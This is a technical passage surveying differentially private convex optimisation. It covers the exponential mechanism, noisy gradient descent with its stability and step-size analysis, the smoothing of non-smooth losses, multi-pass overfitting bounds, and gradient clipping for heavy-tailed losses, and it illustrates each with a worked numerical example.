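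Noise in the objective is not always better than noise on the output. Dwork, Tankala and Zhang (2025), in *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime*, calculate the errors of both methods precisely when $d$ grows in proportion to $n$, and find settings where output perturbation does better on average. They also show how noise in the objective can become expensive. In linear regression, as the loss approaches the squared loss and the regularisation vanishes, the noise adds a multiple of

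$$\frac{(d/n)^2}{(1 - d/n)^3}$$

to the squared estimation error. This factor is 2 when there are half as many features as records, and 810 when there are nine tenths as many. With so little curvature in some directions, even a slight tilt moves the minimiser a long way.

### Sampling a point instead of minimising

The exponential mechanism makes the output random without perturbing anything. It draws $w$ from $W$ with a density proportional to $e^{-k\hat F_S(w)}$, so vectors with a low empirical loss are more likely, and a larger $k$ gives a better fit but less privacy. In 2014, Bassily and colleagues showed that a variant of this mechanism has the optimal excess empirical loss under pure privacy. Gopi, Lee and Liu (2022), in *Private Convex Optimization via Exponential Mechanism*, add a regulariser and sample from the density proportional to

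$$\exp\Big(-k\Big(\hat F_S(w) + \frac\lambda2\|w\|^2\Big)\Big).$$

This reaches the optimal rates under $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-privacy for both the empirical and the population loss, without any condition on smoothness or Hessians.

For neighbouring samples, the logarithms of the two densities differ by $\frac kn(\ell(w, z') - \ell(w, z))$ plus a constant. As a function of $w$, this difference is $k\Delta$-Lipschitz. The exponent is $k\lambda$-strongly convex, and under such a density a Lipschitz function is at least as concentrated as under a normal distribution with variance $1/(k\lambda)$ in every direction. Gopi and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is at least as private as a Gaussian mechanism whose noise per unit of sensitivity is

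$$r = \frac{\sqrt{\lambda/k}}{\Delta}.$$

The comparison is exact for some linear losses on the whole space, where the density is Gaussian. The running example requires $r = 5.10$, a value that does not account for determinants or for dependence on the noise.

Stability enters the population bound through a coupling of the two output distributions. The comparison with the Gaussian mechanism limits their relative entropy, a measure of how different two distributions are, to $k\Delta^2/(2\lambda)$. A theorem of Talagrand turns this into a distance. For a density with a $k\lambda$-strongly convex exponent, some coupling has a root mean square distance of at most

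$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{k\lambda}\cdot\frac{k\Delta^2}{2\lambda}} = \frac\Delta\lambda = \frac{2L}{\lambda n}.$$

The factor $k$ cancels, so the distance is the same as for the exact regularised minimiser, however random the output is. For an $L$-Lipschitz loss, the gap is therefore at most $2L^2/(\lambda n)$.

Gopi and colleagues assume only that the difference between any two losses is $G$-Lipschitz, and they bound the gap by $G^2/(\lambda n)$. (A later theorem in the paper has $G$ where the proof gives $G^2$.) The weaker assumption is enough because subtracting one fixed record's loss from every loss leaves the gap unchanged. For $L$-Lipschitz losses, $G$ can be $2L$, which makes their bound twice as large as the direct one.

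Sampling raises the expected value of the regularised objective by at most $d/k$ above its minimum. Since $k = \lambda/(r\Delta)^2$, the three terms are

$$\frac{2L^2}{\lambda n} + \frac{r^2\Delta^2d}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda M^2}{2}.$$

The middle term is twice the noise term of objective perturbation with $\sigma = r\Delta$. In the running example, the best choice of $\lambda \approx 0.025$ and $k \approx 24{,}000$ gives a bound of 0.025. This is slightly above objective perturbation's 0.023, but the bound also holds for convex Lipschitz losses that are neither smooth nor generalised linear. If the losses are themselves $\lambda$-strongly convex, the learner can drop the regulariser, which removes its bias term, and the remaining two terms have the optimal order for such losses.

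The hard step is now sampling rather than minimising. Gopi and colleagues give an algorithm that alternates between adding Gaussian noise to the current point and drawing a new point near the result, evaluating only a few individual losses per step. It samples only approximately from the target distribution, but the error is counted in $\delta$, so the method doesn't need to add noise a second time. Without smoothness, earlier samplers needed on the order of $n^4d$ gradient evaluations or $nd^3$ loss evaluations to reach the optimal empirical loss, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the example, these are $10^{18}$ and $10^{10}$, while the new sampler needs about $n^2 = 10^8$ loss evaluations. For the population loss, order $nd$ evaluations are enough when $d$ is below $n$, which is about a million in the example, again ignoring logarithmic factors. No private method that only evaluates losses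 can do substantially better.

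## Adding noise to each gradient step

Gradient descent minimises a loss by repeatedly taking a small step against the gradient. A private learner can add noise to each step instead of to the objective or the final answer. Unlike objective perturbation, this method works without an exact minimiser and has a privacy proof that covers every Lipschitz loss.

The version that Bassily and colleagues analysed in 2019 starts at $w_0 = 0$ and takes $T$ steps of size $\eta$. Step $t$ works as follows:

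1. Draw a batch of $m$ records from the sample, uniformly and with replacement.
2. Compute $g_t$, the average gradient of the loss at $w_t$ over the batch, and draw a Gaussian vector $Z_t$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate.
3. Let $w_{t+1}$ be the point of $W$ nearest to $w_t - \eta(g_t + Z_t)$.

The output $\bar w$ is the average of $w_0, \ldots, w_{T-1}$. The noise and the batch size are

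$$\sigma = \frac{L\sqrt{8T\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}, \qquad m = \max\Big\{n\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{4T}},\ 1\Big\}.$$

(The paper averages $w_1$ to $w_T$ and allows any starting point in $W$. Its bound on the fit needs a start within $M$ of the best vector, which $w_0 = 0$ guarantees.)

### Why this much noise is enough

Suppose first that every batch is the whole sample. Replacing one record then changes each average gradient by at most $\Delta = 2L/n$. The $T$ noise vectors together form one long Gaussian vector, and the $T$ changes together form a vector of length at most $\Delta\sqrt T$. The whole run is therefore at least as private as a single Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity $\Delta\sqrt T$. Each gradient depends on earlier noise, but this does no harm because $Z_t$ is fresh at every step. The noise per unit of sensitivity is

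$$\frac{\sigma}{\Delta\sqrt T} = \frac{\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

which is 6.07 in the running example, where 5.10 would be enough.

With smaller batches, a record in the batch can change the average by $2L/m$, which is more than $2L/n$. But the record enters only about a fraction $m/n$ of the batches, and an observer does not know which ones. The two effects roughly cancel if the noise hides each appearance reasonably well, so $m$ must not be too small. For the exact guarantee, Bassily and colleagues use the moments accountant, a method Abadi and others published in 2016 for adding up the privacy loss of many such steps.

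In the running example, the 2019 theorem sets $T = 1{,}250$, which gives $m \approx 141$ and $\sigma \approx 0.043$. The noise vector has length about 0.43, while the gradients have length at most 1. The run computes about 177,000 gradients, or about 18 passes over the data.

### Stability without strong convexity

Let $S$ and $S'$ differ only at position $k$, where $S$ contains $z$ and $S'$ contains $z'$. We run the algorithm on both samples with the same batch positions and noise, which gives two sequences of vectors, $w_t$ and $w_t'$. They start at the same point, so we need to find how fast they separate.

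A gradient step on the same function does not push them apart if the function is convex and $\beta$-smooth and $\eta \le 2/\beta$. Hardt and colleagues built their stability analysis on this fact. For such a function $f$, a standard inequality says that

$$\langle\nabla f(w) - \nabla f(v),\, w - v\rangle \ge \frac1\beta\|\nabla f(w) - \nabla f(v)\|^2.$$

Expanding the squared distance after the step and applying this inequality gives

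$$\begin{aligned}\|(w - \eta\nabla f(w)) - (v - \eta\nabla f(v))\|^2 &\le \|w - v\|^2 - \eta\Big(\frac2\beta - \eta\Big)\|\nabla f(w) - \nabla f(v)\|^2 \\ &\le \|w - v\|^2.\end{aligned}$$

In one dimension, the step multiplies the distance by $1 - \eta c$, where $c$ is an average of the second derivative and lies between 0 and $\beta$. The multiplier therefore stays between $-1$ and $1$.

Only the replaced record can separate the runs. Suppose that position $k$ appears $r$ times in the batch. The step on $S'$ then equals the step that the learner would have taken from $w_t'$ with the records of $S$, plus the correction

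$$\frac{\eta r}{m}\big(\nabla\ell(w_t', z) - \nabla\ell(w_t', z')\big),$$

whose length is at most $2L\eta r/m$. The shared noise cancels, and projecting onto $W$ does not increase the distance, so

$$\|w_{t+1} - w_{t+1}'\| \le \|w_t - w_t'\| + \frac{2L\eta r}{m}.$$

The average of $r$ is $m/n$. The expected distance therefore grows by at most $2L\eta/n$ per step, and after $t$ steps it is at most $2L\eta t/n$. Averaging over $t = 0, \ldots, T-1$ gives

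$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar w - \bar w'\| \le \frac{L\eta(T-1)}{n}, \qquad \gamma \le \frac{L^2\eta T}{n}.$$

This bound does not depend on the batch size or the noise level. It equals the bound for a regularised minimiser with $\lambda = 2/(\eta T)$, which is 0.057 in the example. Stopping early therefore has the same stabilising effect as a penalty on long vectors. The bound doubles if the learner outputs its last vector instead of the average.

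The stability bound is nearly tight for the problem with nothing to learn, where the records are random unit vectors and the loss is $-\langle w, z\rangle$. Until gradient descent without noise reaches the edge of $W$, its iterates are $w_t = \eta t\bar z$, so the expected gap of the averaged output is $\eta(T-1)/(2n)$, half of the bound.

If every loss is $\lambda$-strongly convex and $\eta \le 1/\beta$, each gradient step also shrinks the distance by a factor of $1 - \eta\lambda$. Hardt and colleagues show that this limits the expected distance to $2L/(\lambda n)$ for any number of steps. The exact minimiser has the same bound. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026) prove in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* that momentum, which reuses earlier gradients to speed up training, worsens an average form of stability by at most a constant factor that depends on the momentum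 parameter.

### Choosing the step size and the number of steps

The bound on the fit comes from following the distance to a fixed vector $v \in W$. Since projection does not increase distances,

$$\|w_{t+1} - v\|^2 \le \|w_t - v\|^2 - 2\eta\langle g_t + Z_t,\, w_t - v\rangle + \eta^2\|g_t + Z_t\|^2.$$

Given $w_t$, the average of $g_t + Z_t$ is the gradient of the empirical loss. By convexity, the middle term is therefore at most $-2\eta(\hat F_S(w_t) - \hat F_S(v))$ on average. The last term is at most $\eta^2(L^2 + \sigma^2d)$ on average. Summing over the steps, with the empirical minimiser as $v$, gives

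$$\mathbb{E}[\hat F_S(\bar w)] - \min_{w\in W}\hat F_S(w) \le \frac{M^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\eta L^2}{2} + \frac{\eta\sigma^2d}{2}.$$

Bassily and colleagues state the last term without the division by 2. With their version and $\eta = M/(L\sqrt T)$, the expected excess population loss is at most

$$LM\Big(\underbrace{\frac{1}{\sqrt T}}_{\text{optimisation}} + \underbrace{\frac{8\,d\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2n^2}\sqrt T}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sqrt T}{n}}_{\text{stability}}\Big).$$

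More steps reduce the first term and increase the other two. The theorem takes

$$T = \min\Big\{\frac n8,\ \frac{\varepsilon^2n^2}{32\,d\log(1/\delta)}\Big\},$$

which keeps the noise term below a quarter of the optimisation term and the stability term below an eighth. The table shows the running example for several values of $T$.

| Steps $T$ | Passes over the data | Optimisation | Noise | Stability | Sum |
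|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
| 1,250 | 18 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.037 |
| 4,000 | 32 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.031 |
| 100,000 | 158 | 0.003 | 0.047 | 0.032 | 0.081 |

With the theorem's choice of 1,250 steps, $\eta$ is about 0.028. Optimisation and noise together contribute about 0.033 to the total, and stability contributes about 0.004. Halving the noise term lowers the total from 0.037 to 0.034. The theorem's bound is 0.10 because its constant of 10 also covers problems where the privacy term is larger than the sampling term. For those problems, the same calculation gives up to 7.8 times the privacy term, compared with at most 3.9 times the sampling term in this example.

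In the example, the condition $\eta \le 2/\beta$ holds for $\beta$ up to about 71, so the logistic loss, which has $\beta = \frac14$, easily satisfies it.

### Why one pass is too few

Without privacy, a single pass of stochastic gradient descent achieves the optimal rate, and the proof does not need stability. As long as each step uses a new record, its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient, so the argument above bounds the population loss directly.

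A private learner can also make one pass, using $T = n/m$ separate batches. Each record then affects only one step, and the noise has to hide only that step. Write $q$ for the required noise per unit of sensitivity, so that $\sigma = 2Lq/m$. With the best step size, the excess population loss is at most

$$M\sqrt{\frac{L^2 + \sigma^2d}{T}} = LM\sqrt{\frac mn + \frac{4q^2d}{mn}}.$$

Larger batches make each gradient less noisy but leave fewer steps. The best batch size is $m = 2q\sqrt d$, which makes the noise vector about as long as the largest possible gradient. The bound is then $2LM\sqrt{q\sqrt d/n}$, which has the same $d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$ dependence as the bound for a single round of output perturbation. In the example, where $q = 5.10$ and the batch size is 102, the bound is 0.14.

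The one-pass method of Feldman, Koren and Talwar avoids this for smooth losses by adding noise only at the end of each phase. The noisy gradient method instead makes more passes over the data, so the noise averages out over more steps. Because these passes reuse records, the direct argument for the population loss no longer works, and the analysis uses the stability bound.

### Why too many passes hurt

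Each time the algorithm revisits the replaced record, the two runs can move further apart. With $\eta = M/(L\sqrt T)$, the product $\eta T$ grows like $\sqrt T$, and so does the stability bound. The noise term grows at the same rate, because each step gets a smaller share of the privacy budget as $T$ increases.

Extra steps do no harm, however, if the learner shortens them enough. Choosing the best $\eta$ for each $T$ makes the bound fall steadily towards

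$$LM\sqrt{\frac2n + \frac{16\,d\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2n^2}},$$

which is 0.022 in the example. With 100,000 steps, reducing $\eta$ from 0.0032 to 0.00045 lowers the bound from 0.081 to just above this limit. The price is computation, since the run needs about nine times as many gradients as the 2019 setting. For smooth losses, then, the danger lies in a large $\eta T$ and not in the number of passes itself.

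### Smoothing a loss with corners

If the loss has a corner, gradient steps on the same record can move two points farther apart. For the loss $|w|$, a step of size 0.028 moves the points $0.001$ and $-0.001$ to $-0.027$ and $0.027$, which increases the distance between them from 0.002 to 0.054.

The first remedy is to round off the corners. The Moreau envelope of a loss is

$$\ell_\beta(w, z) = \min_{v\in W}\Big\{\ell(v, z) + \frac\beta2\|w - v\|^2\Big\}.$$

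It is convex and $\beta$-smooth. For $|w|$, the envelope is the parabola $\frac\beta2w^2$ when $|w| \le 1/\beta$ and the shifted line $|w| - \frac{1}{2\beta}$ elsewhere. In general, let $v^*$ be the minimising vector and $r = \|w - v^*\|$. The envelope is never above the loss, since $v = w$ is an allowed choice, and it is below the loss by

$$\ell(w, z) - \ell(v^*, z) - \frac\beta2r^2 \le Lr - \frac\beta2r^2 \le \frac{L^2}{2\beta}.$$

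Running the noisy gradient method on the envelope therefore adds at most $L^2/(2\beta)$ to the excess population loss. A larger $\beta$ makes the approximation more accurate but requires shorter steps.

In the running example, Bassily and colleagues set $\beta = 25$, which gives an approximation error of 0.02. Their theorem gives a bound of 24 times the larger of the sampling and privacy terms, which is 0.24 here. Their estimate that the envelope is $2L$-Lipschitz doubles the main part of this bound from 0.10 to 0.20. The constant $2L$ can be improved to $L$. The function inside the minimum is $\beta$-strongly convex, so its value at $w$ exceeds its minimum by at least $\frac\beta2r^2$. This gives $\beta r^2 \le \ell(w, z) - \ell(v^*, z) \le Lr$. The gradient of the envelope is $\beta(w - v^*)$, so its length is at most $L$. With 1,250 steps and the largest allowed $\beta$ of 71, the approximation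 error is 0.007 and the total bound is 0.044.

The drawback is the running time, because each gradient of the envelope requires solving a small minimisation problem to find $v^*$. Bassily and colleagues solve it with ordinary gradient descent and limit the error in each gradient to $L/n$. The outer gradient steps do not amplify these errors, so the errors at most double the stability bound, and they add only $2LM/n$ to the empirical loss. But in the example, computing one gradient of the envelope this way takes up to $5\times10^{11}$ ordinary gradient computations. For some losses, such as the absolute value, a formula for $v^*$ makes these computations unnecessary.

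### Stability on the original non-smooth loss

In 2020, Bassily and colleagues showed that the learner can skip the smoothing if it takes many tiny steps. At a corner, the learner uses any subgradient, the slope of a plane that touches the loss there and stays below it. Let $g$ and $g'$ be subgradients of the same convex loss at $w_t$ and $w_t'$. Convexity implies that $\langle g - g', w_t - w_t'\rangle \ge 0$, and therefore

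$$\|(w_t - \eta g) - (w_t' - \eta g')\|^2 \le \|w_t - w_t'\|^2 + \eta^2\|g - g'\|^2 \le \|w_t - w_t'\|^2 + 4L^2\eta^2.$$

The runs can now separate at every step, but it is the squared distance that grows by a fixed amount. After $T$ steps, this effect contributes at most $2L\eta\sqrt T$ to the distance. Including the replaced record, the analysis gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar w - \bar w'\| \le 2L\eta\sqrt T + \frac{4L\eta T}{n}.$$

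With the earlier step size $\eta = M/(L\sqrt T)$, the new first term equals $2M$, the diameter of $W$, for every $T$, so that step size no longer gives a useful bound. A useful bound needs $\eta\sqrt T$ to be at most of order $M/(L\sqrt n)$, while a good fit needs $\eta T$ to be at least of order $M\sqrt n/L$. Dividing the second condition by the first, we find that $\sqrt T$ must be at least of order $n$. The 2020 paper proves that varying the step size cannot avoid this requirement.

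The private algorithm in that paper therefore takes $n^2$ steps with one record each. In the running example, it takes $10^8$ steps of size $10^{-6}$. The noise vector at each step is about 121 times as long as the largest possible gradient, but the noise mostly averages out over so many small steps. The stability terms are 0.02 and 0.04, and optimisation and noise together add 0.012, for a total of about 0.07. Reducing the step size to $2.7\times10^{-7}$ lowers the total to 0.037. The method achieves the optimal rate for every convex Lipschitz loss. It uses $10^8$ gradient computations, far fewer than the smoothing method needs with the paper's solver.

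Bassily and colleagues left open whether private learning with non-smooth losses requires a quadratic running time. Gopi, Lee and Liu later showed that it does not if the dimension $d$ is well below $n$, since their sampler needs only about $nd$ loss evaluations.

### The extra term is real

The 2020 paper also shows that the term $\eta\sqrt T$ is necessary in high dimensions. The example has two kinds of record. The loss on an ordinary record is

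$$\max\{0,\ w_1 - \nu,\ \ldots,\ w_D - \nu\}$$

for a tiny positive $\nu$. The loss on a special record is linear and very slightly favours raising all $D$ coordinates. If the sample contains only ordinary records, gradient descent starts at zero, finds a zero gradient and never moves.

Replacing one record with a special one makes the first step of full-batch gradient descent lift every coordinate just above $\nu$. The subgradient then points along one of the largest coordinates, and the next step lowers that coordinate by about $\eta$. Each later step does the same to another coordinate that is now among the largest. After $T$ steps, about $T$ coordinates have each moved by about $\eta$. These moves are perpendicular, so the distance between the two runs is about $\eta\sqrt T$, until it reaches the order of the radius.

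The construction needs at least $\min\{T, 1/\eta^2\}$ features when $L = M = 1$, which is $10^8$ for the private algorithm above. With the running example's 100 features, it separates the runs by only about $10\eta$, so the bound may be far too pessimistic. The construction is also fragile because a random starting point would move the learner away from the sharp corner. Noise in the gradient steps would probably do the same, so the example does not show that the noisy method is equally unstable.

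### When instability becomes overfitting

An unstable algorithm, such as one pass of stochastic gradient descent, can still have a low population loss. With $\eta = 1/\sqrt n$ and $T = n$, the stability bound for non-smooth losses is vacuous, but the excess population loss has the optimal order. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) study the effect of a second pass in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*.

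They construct a problem, with a dimension proportional to $n$, where a second pass with the same step size raises the excess population loss to a constant. More generally, with $L = M = 1$, the worst-case excess from the end of the second pass onwards is of order

$$\frac{1}{\eta T} + \eta\sqrt T.$$

The problem combines a version of Feldman's loss, which has a bad minimiser for each sample, with a second term that moves the learner towards that minimiser. The learner cannot move towards it during the first pass because it has not yet processed the whole sample. After one pass, the learner's position can encode every record, and later gradients can depend on this information.

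Even the best step size leaves an excess of order $T^{-1/4}$ in this worst case. With 10,000 records and constants set to 1, the excess is 0.17 after two passes and falls to 0.02 only after 10,000 passes, which is again $n^2$ steps. A better stability proof alone would therefore not remove the 2020 method's long running time, at least for ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size.

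Vansover-Hager and colleagues also show why stability cannot explain the success of the first pass. In high dimensions, the empirical loss after one pass can exceed the population loss by a constant. Uniform stability bounds the gap between the two losses in both directions, so it cannot give a small bound here. From the second pass on, the stability bound has the right order of magnitude.

### How fast gradient descent overfits

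The lower bounds so far concern the term $\eta\sqrt T$, which vanishes if the steps become small enough. The upper bound has another term, $\eta T/n$, which suggests that even very small steps eventually lead to overfitting. Until recently, the known examples of such overfitting required a training time exponential in $n$.

Burla and Livni prove in their 2026 paper that polynomial time is enough. For full-batch gradient descent on the unit ball with 1-Lipschitz losses, they construct a problem in dimension $6n$ where the excess population loss is at least of order

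$$\min\Big\{\sqrt{\frac{\eta T}{n^{3/2}}},\ 1\Big\}$$

with probability at least $1/2$, whenever $\eta T > \sqrt n$. One consequence already follows from their result on empirical minimisers. If the steps are short, gradient descent has an excess empirical loss of order $1/(\eta T)$. Once $\eta T$ reaches the order of $n^{3/2}$, this falls below the threshold at which every near-minimiser of their problem has a high population loss.

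For shorter training, they follow the path of gradient descent directly. The part of the vector that encodes the sample moves first. Its link to the other part then pulls that part a little at each step towards the bad vector for that sample. The table compares the lower bound with the stability term for 10,000 records, with constants set to 1 and steps short enough that $\eta\sqrt T$ is negligible.

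| $\eta T$ | Lower bound on the excess | Stability term $\eta T/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | above 1 |

The two bounds agree at $\eta T = \sqrt n$, where a well-tuned learner would stop anyway. Below that point, the worst-case excess is known to be $1/(\eta T) + \eta\sqrt T$ up to constants. Above it, the bounds differ by at most a factor of $n^{1/4}$, which is 10 here, and nobody has yet shown which is closer to the true excess.

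For smooth losses, the stability bound has only the term $\eta T/n$, and the lower bounds from these two papers don't apply. For generalised linear models, smooth or not, the expected gap in the running example stays below 0.02 however long the learner trains.

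## Losses with a large or infinite Lipschitz constant

Most of the results so far assume that one constant $L$ limits the steepness of the loss on every possible record. Least squares regression breaks this assumption when the features are unbounded. Its loss is $\frac12(\langle w, x\rangle - y)^2$ and its gradient is $(\langle w, x\rangle - y)x$. On a ball of radius $M$, the Lipschitz constant of the loss on the record $z = (x, y)$ is therefore

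$$L_z = M\|x\|^2 + |y|\,\|x\|,$$

which has no upper limit if the features are, for example, normally distributed.

Cutting off the data at a huge value makes $L$ finite but doesn't help much. *Private Stochastic Optimization with Large Worst-Case Lipschitz Parameter* (Lowy and Razaviyayn, 2022) considers one-dimensional regression with $M = 1$, where $x$ and $y$ are normal with variance at most 1, cut off at $\pm10^{10}$. Then $L$ is at least $10^{20}$, although almost every record has a gradient of moderate norm.

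A single extreme record can ruin both the privacy and the stability analysis. Suppose 10,000 records all have $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, and $\lambda = 0.02$. The regularised minimiser is 0. Replacing one record by $x = y = 1{,}000$ moves it to 0.99, almost the full radius of $W$. To hide this change, output perturbation would need noise with a standard deviation of about 5, so the output would be mostly noise. The same replacement raises the loss on a test record with $x = 1{,}000$ and $y = 0$ from 0 to about 490,000, so $\gamma$ is at least that large.

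A standard normal feature practically never reaches 10, so records with values that large hardly affect the population loss, but the privacy guarantee must still cover them.

### A bound on the average steepness

Work on this problem replaces the bound on every $L_z$ by a bound on a moment. For some $k \ge 2$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[L_z^k\big] \le G_k^k,$$

where the learner knows $G_k$ in advance. The smallest valid constants satisfy $G_2 \le G_k \le L$, and $G_k$ approaches $L$ as $k$ grows. In the truncated regression example, Lowy and Razaviyayn bound $G_2$, $G_4$ and $G_8$ by 5, 8 and 14. For least squares in general, $G_k$ is finite if the features and labels have finite moments of order $2k$.

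Two earlier analyses, from 2020 and 2022, also used moment bounds but required the loss on every record to be $\beta$-smooth. Lowy and Razaviyayn point out that this brings back the assumption of a uniform Lipschitz constant, because a $\beta$-smooth loss whose gradient is zero somewhere in $W$ has gradient norm at most $2\beta M$ throughout $W$.

### Clipping and its bias

The usual remedy is to clip gradients. If a record's gradient is longer than a threshold $C$, the learner shortens it to length $C$ and keeps its direction. Replacing one record then changes the average gradient by at most $2C/n$, so $C$ replaces $L$ in the privacy analysis.

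Clipping also biases the average gradient. It removes $\|g\| - C$ from a gradient $g$ longer than $C$, so the average amount it removes is at most

$$\int_C^\infty \Pr[L_z > t]\,dt \le \int_C^\infty \frac{G_k^k}{t^k}\,dt = \frac{G_k^k}{(k-1)\,C^{k-1}}.$$

A higher threshold lowers this bias but requires more noise. Write $a = \sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}/(\varepsilon n)$ for the optimal privacy term when $L = M = 1$. Leaving out constants, noise and bias together cost

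$$M\Big(Ca + \frac{G_k^k}{(k-1)C^{k-1}}\Big),$$

which is smallest at $C = G_ka^{-1/k}$. The cost is then $\frac{k}{k-1}MG_ka^{1-1/k}$. With the running example's $n$, $d$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and with $G_k = M = 1$, $a$ is about 0.0043. For $k = 2$ the best threshold is about 15 and the cost is 0.13. For $k = 4$ they are 3.9 and 0.022.

The best threshold grows like $n^{1/k}$. With a fixed threshold, the bias remains however much data the learner has. *DP-SGD with weight clipping* (2023) demonstrates this with a regression whose labels are a straight line plus an error. At the true line the average gradient is zero, but with $C = 1$ the average clipped gradient has length 0.78, so gradient descent moves away from the right answer. This happens when the error is $10$ on a tenth of the records and $-10/9$ on the rest. These errors average to zero, but clipping gives every record equal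 weight, so the more numerous negative errors outweigh the positive ones. According to *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates* (2025), per-record clipping at an arbitrary threshold is also expected to leave an error even without privacy noise.

*Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (2020) shows that, for generalised linear models, clipped gradient descent minimises a different convex loss. In least squares, the gradient is the number $\langle w, x\rangle - y$ times $x$, and clipping caps the number's magnitude at $C/\|x\|$. The clipped gradient is the gradient of the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. This loss is convex and $C$-Lipschitz, so the earlier results for such losses apply to it.

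For other losses, clipped gradients need not be the gradients of any convex function. Gradient steps on a smooth convex function never push two points apart, but clipped steps can. Take $f(w) = \frac12w_1^2 + 50w_2^2$, a step size of 0.01 and the points $(2, 0.02)$ and $(1, 0)$. An ordinary step reduces the distance between them from 1.0002 to 0.99. With gradients clipped to length 1, the distance rises to 1.003. The stability proof for the noisy gradient method therefore fails with clipping. Asi, Liu and Tian (2024), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, avoid this problem for smooth losses by privately counting how often the algorithm clips and stopping it if the count is too high. Their method runs in nearly linear time if $\beta$ is at most of order $\frac{G_k}{M}\varepsilon^{1.5}\sqrt{n/d}$, ignoring logarithms. This bound is 10 in the example's units.

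### Generalisation needs only the second moment

The stability bound $2L^2/(\lambda n)$ for regularised minimisers uses the worst-case $L$ twice. Tracking the individual records shows that bounding the expected gap does not require the worst case.

Let $u$ and $v$ be the regularised minimisers on $S$ and $S^{(i)}$, where a fresh record $z'$ has replaced $z_i$. The proof of the stability bound compares only the losses on these two records, so it gives

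$$\|u - v\| \le \frac{L_{z_i} + L_{z'}}{\lambda n}.$$

The exact formula for the expected gap involves only the change in loss at $z'$, which is at most $L_{z'}\|u - v\|$. Since $z_i$ and $z'$ are independent,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{generalisation gap}\big] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[L_{z'}L_{z_i}] + \mathbb{E}[L_{z'}^2]}{\lambda n} \le \frac{2G_2^2}{\lambda n}.$$

This is the old bound with $G_2$ in place of $L$. Lowy and Razaviyayn get the same constant from a condition on the average squared distance between the outputs on $S$ and $S^{(i)}$. Others had used this condition only for smooth losses.

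Adding the bias $\lambda M^2/2$ and choosing the best $\lambda$ bounds the expected excess population loss by $2G_2M/\sqrt n$. In the truncated regression example with 10,000 records, this bound is at most 0.1, even though $L$ is $10^{20}$ and no useful $\gamma$ exists.

Privacy still requires a worst-case bound rather than an average one, so the learner has to enforce a hard limit $C$ on each record's influence, by clipping or with a Lipschitz surrogate. But $C$ now affects only the noise and the bias, and the sampling error depends on $G_2$.

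### Population localisation

Asi and colleagues turn this separation into a general reduction. Like the phased method for Lipschitz losses, it solves a series of regularised problems, each centred on the previous answer. Phase $i$ works as follows, starting from $w_0 = 0$:

1. Take $n/2^i$ fresh records and divide them into $J$ groups. Set $\lambda_i = 32^{i-1}\lambda_1$.
2. On each group, run a private solver for the empirical loss plus $\frac{\lambda_i}{2}\|w - w_{i-1}\|^2$.
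3. Let $w_i$ be one of the $J$ answers that has more than half of all the answers close to it.

The solver only has to return a point near its group's regularised minimiser with probability somewhat above one half. It doesn't need to be stable, and its population loss doesn't matter.

Let $w_i^*$ minimise the regularised population objective $F(w) + \frac{\lambda_i}2\|w - w_{i-1}\|^2$. By the second-moment bound, the regularised empirical minimiser on a group of $m$ records has an expected excess of at most $2G_2^2/(\lambda_im)$ on this objective. By strong convexity, its mean squared distance from $w_i^*$ is at most $4G_2^2/(\lambda_i^2m)$, so a solver output close to the empirical minimiser is also close to $w_i^*$.

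Step 3 makes failure unlikely. Suppose more than half of the answers are within $r$ of $w_i^*$. These good answers are within $2r$ of one another, so at least one answer has more than half of the others within $2r$. Any such answer is within $2r$ of a good answer, and therefore within $3r$ of $w_i^*$.

Suppose the chosen answer in phase $i$ is within $4^{i-1}\tau/\lambda_i$ of $w_i^*$, where the factor $4^{i-1}$ allows for the shrinking groups. Write $w_0^* = w^*$. As in the phased method, the population loss rises by at most $\frac{\lambda_i}{2}\|w_{i-1}^* - w_{i-1}\|^2$ from $w_{i-1}^*$ to $w_i^*$. This is at most $\lambda_1M^2/2$ in the first phase and $16\tau^2/\lambda_1$ in the second, and its bound then halves from phase to phase. The total is at most

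$$\frac{\lambda_1M^2}{2} + \frac{32\tau^2}{\lambda_1},$$

plus a negligible term for the last answer. With $\lambda_1 = 8\tau/M$ this is $8M\tau$. The whole problem thus reduces to finding a private solver with a small $\tau$.

### The rate for (ε, δ)-privacy

The solver that Asi and colleagues use is noisy gradient descent on all the records of a group. It clips the gradient of each record's loss but not the gradient of the regulariser, which doesn't depend on the data and so needs no protection. Its error gives

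$$\tau \approx \frac{G_2}{\sqrt n} + G_k\Big(\frac{\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}\Big)^{1-1/k}$$

up to logarithmic factors, and the excess population loss is of order $M\tau$ with high probability. The theorem assumes convexity and the moment bound, but no smoothness. In the truncated regression example with $d = 1$, the privacy term is 0.10, 0.024 or 0.016, depending on whether the learner uses $k = 2$, 4 or 8. The bounded-gradient rate would give $4\times10^{16}$.

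In 2022, Lowy and Razaviyayn obtained the same exponent but with $G_{2k}$ in place of $G_k$. Their analysis averages the squared clipping bias over samples, and this average can depend on moments of order $2k$. In the new reduction, success with constant probability is enough, so one can apply Markov's inequality to the bias itself, which requires only $G_k$.

The proof uses at least $400\log(I/\rho)$ groups for $I$ phases, which is about 2,100 in the running example with $\rho = 0.01$, so each run of the solver in the first phase would get two or three records. The theorem therefore describes how the loss scales but gives no useful guarantee at this sample size.

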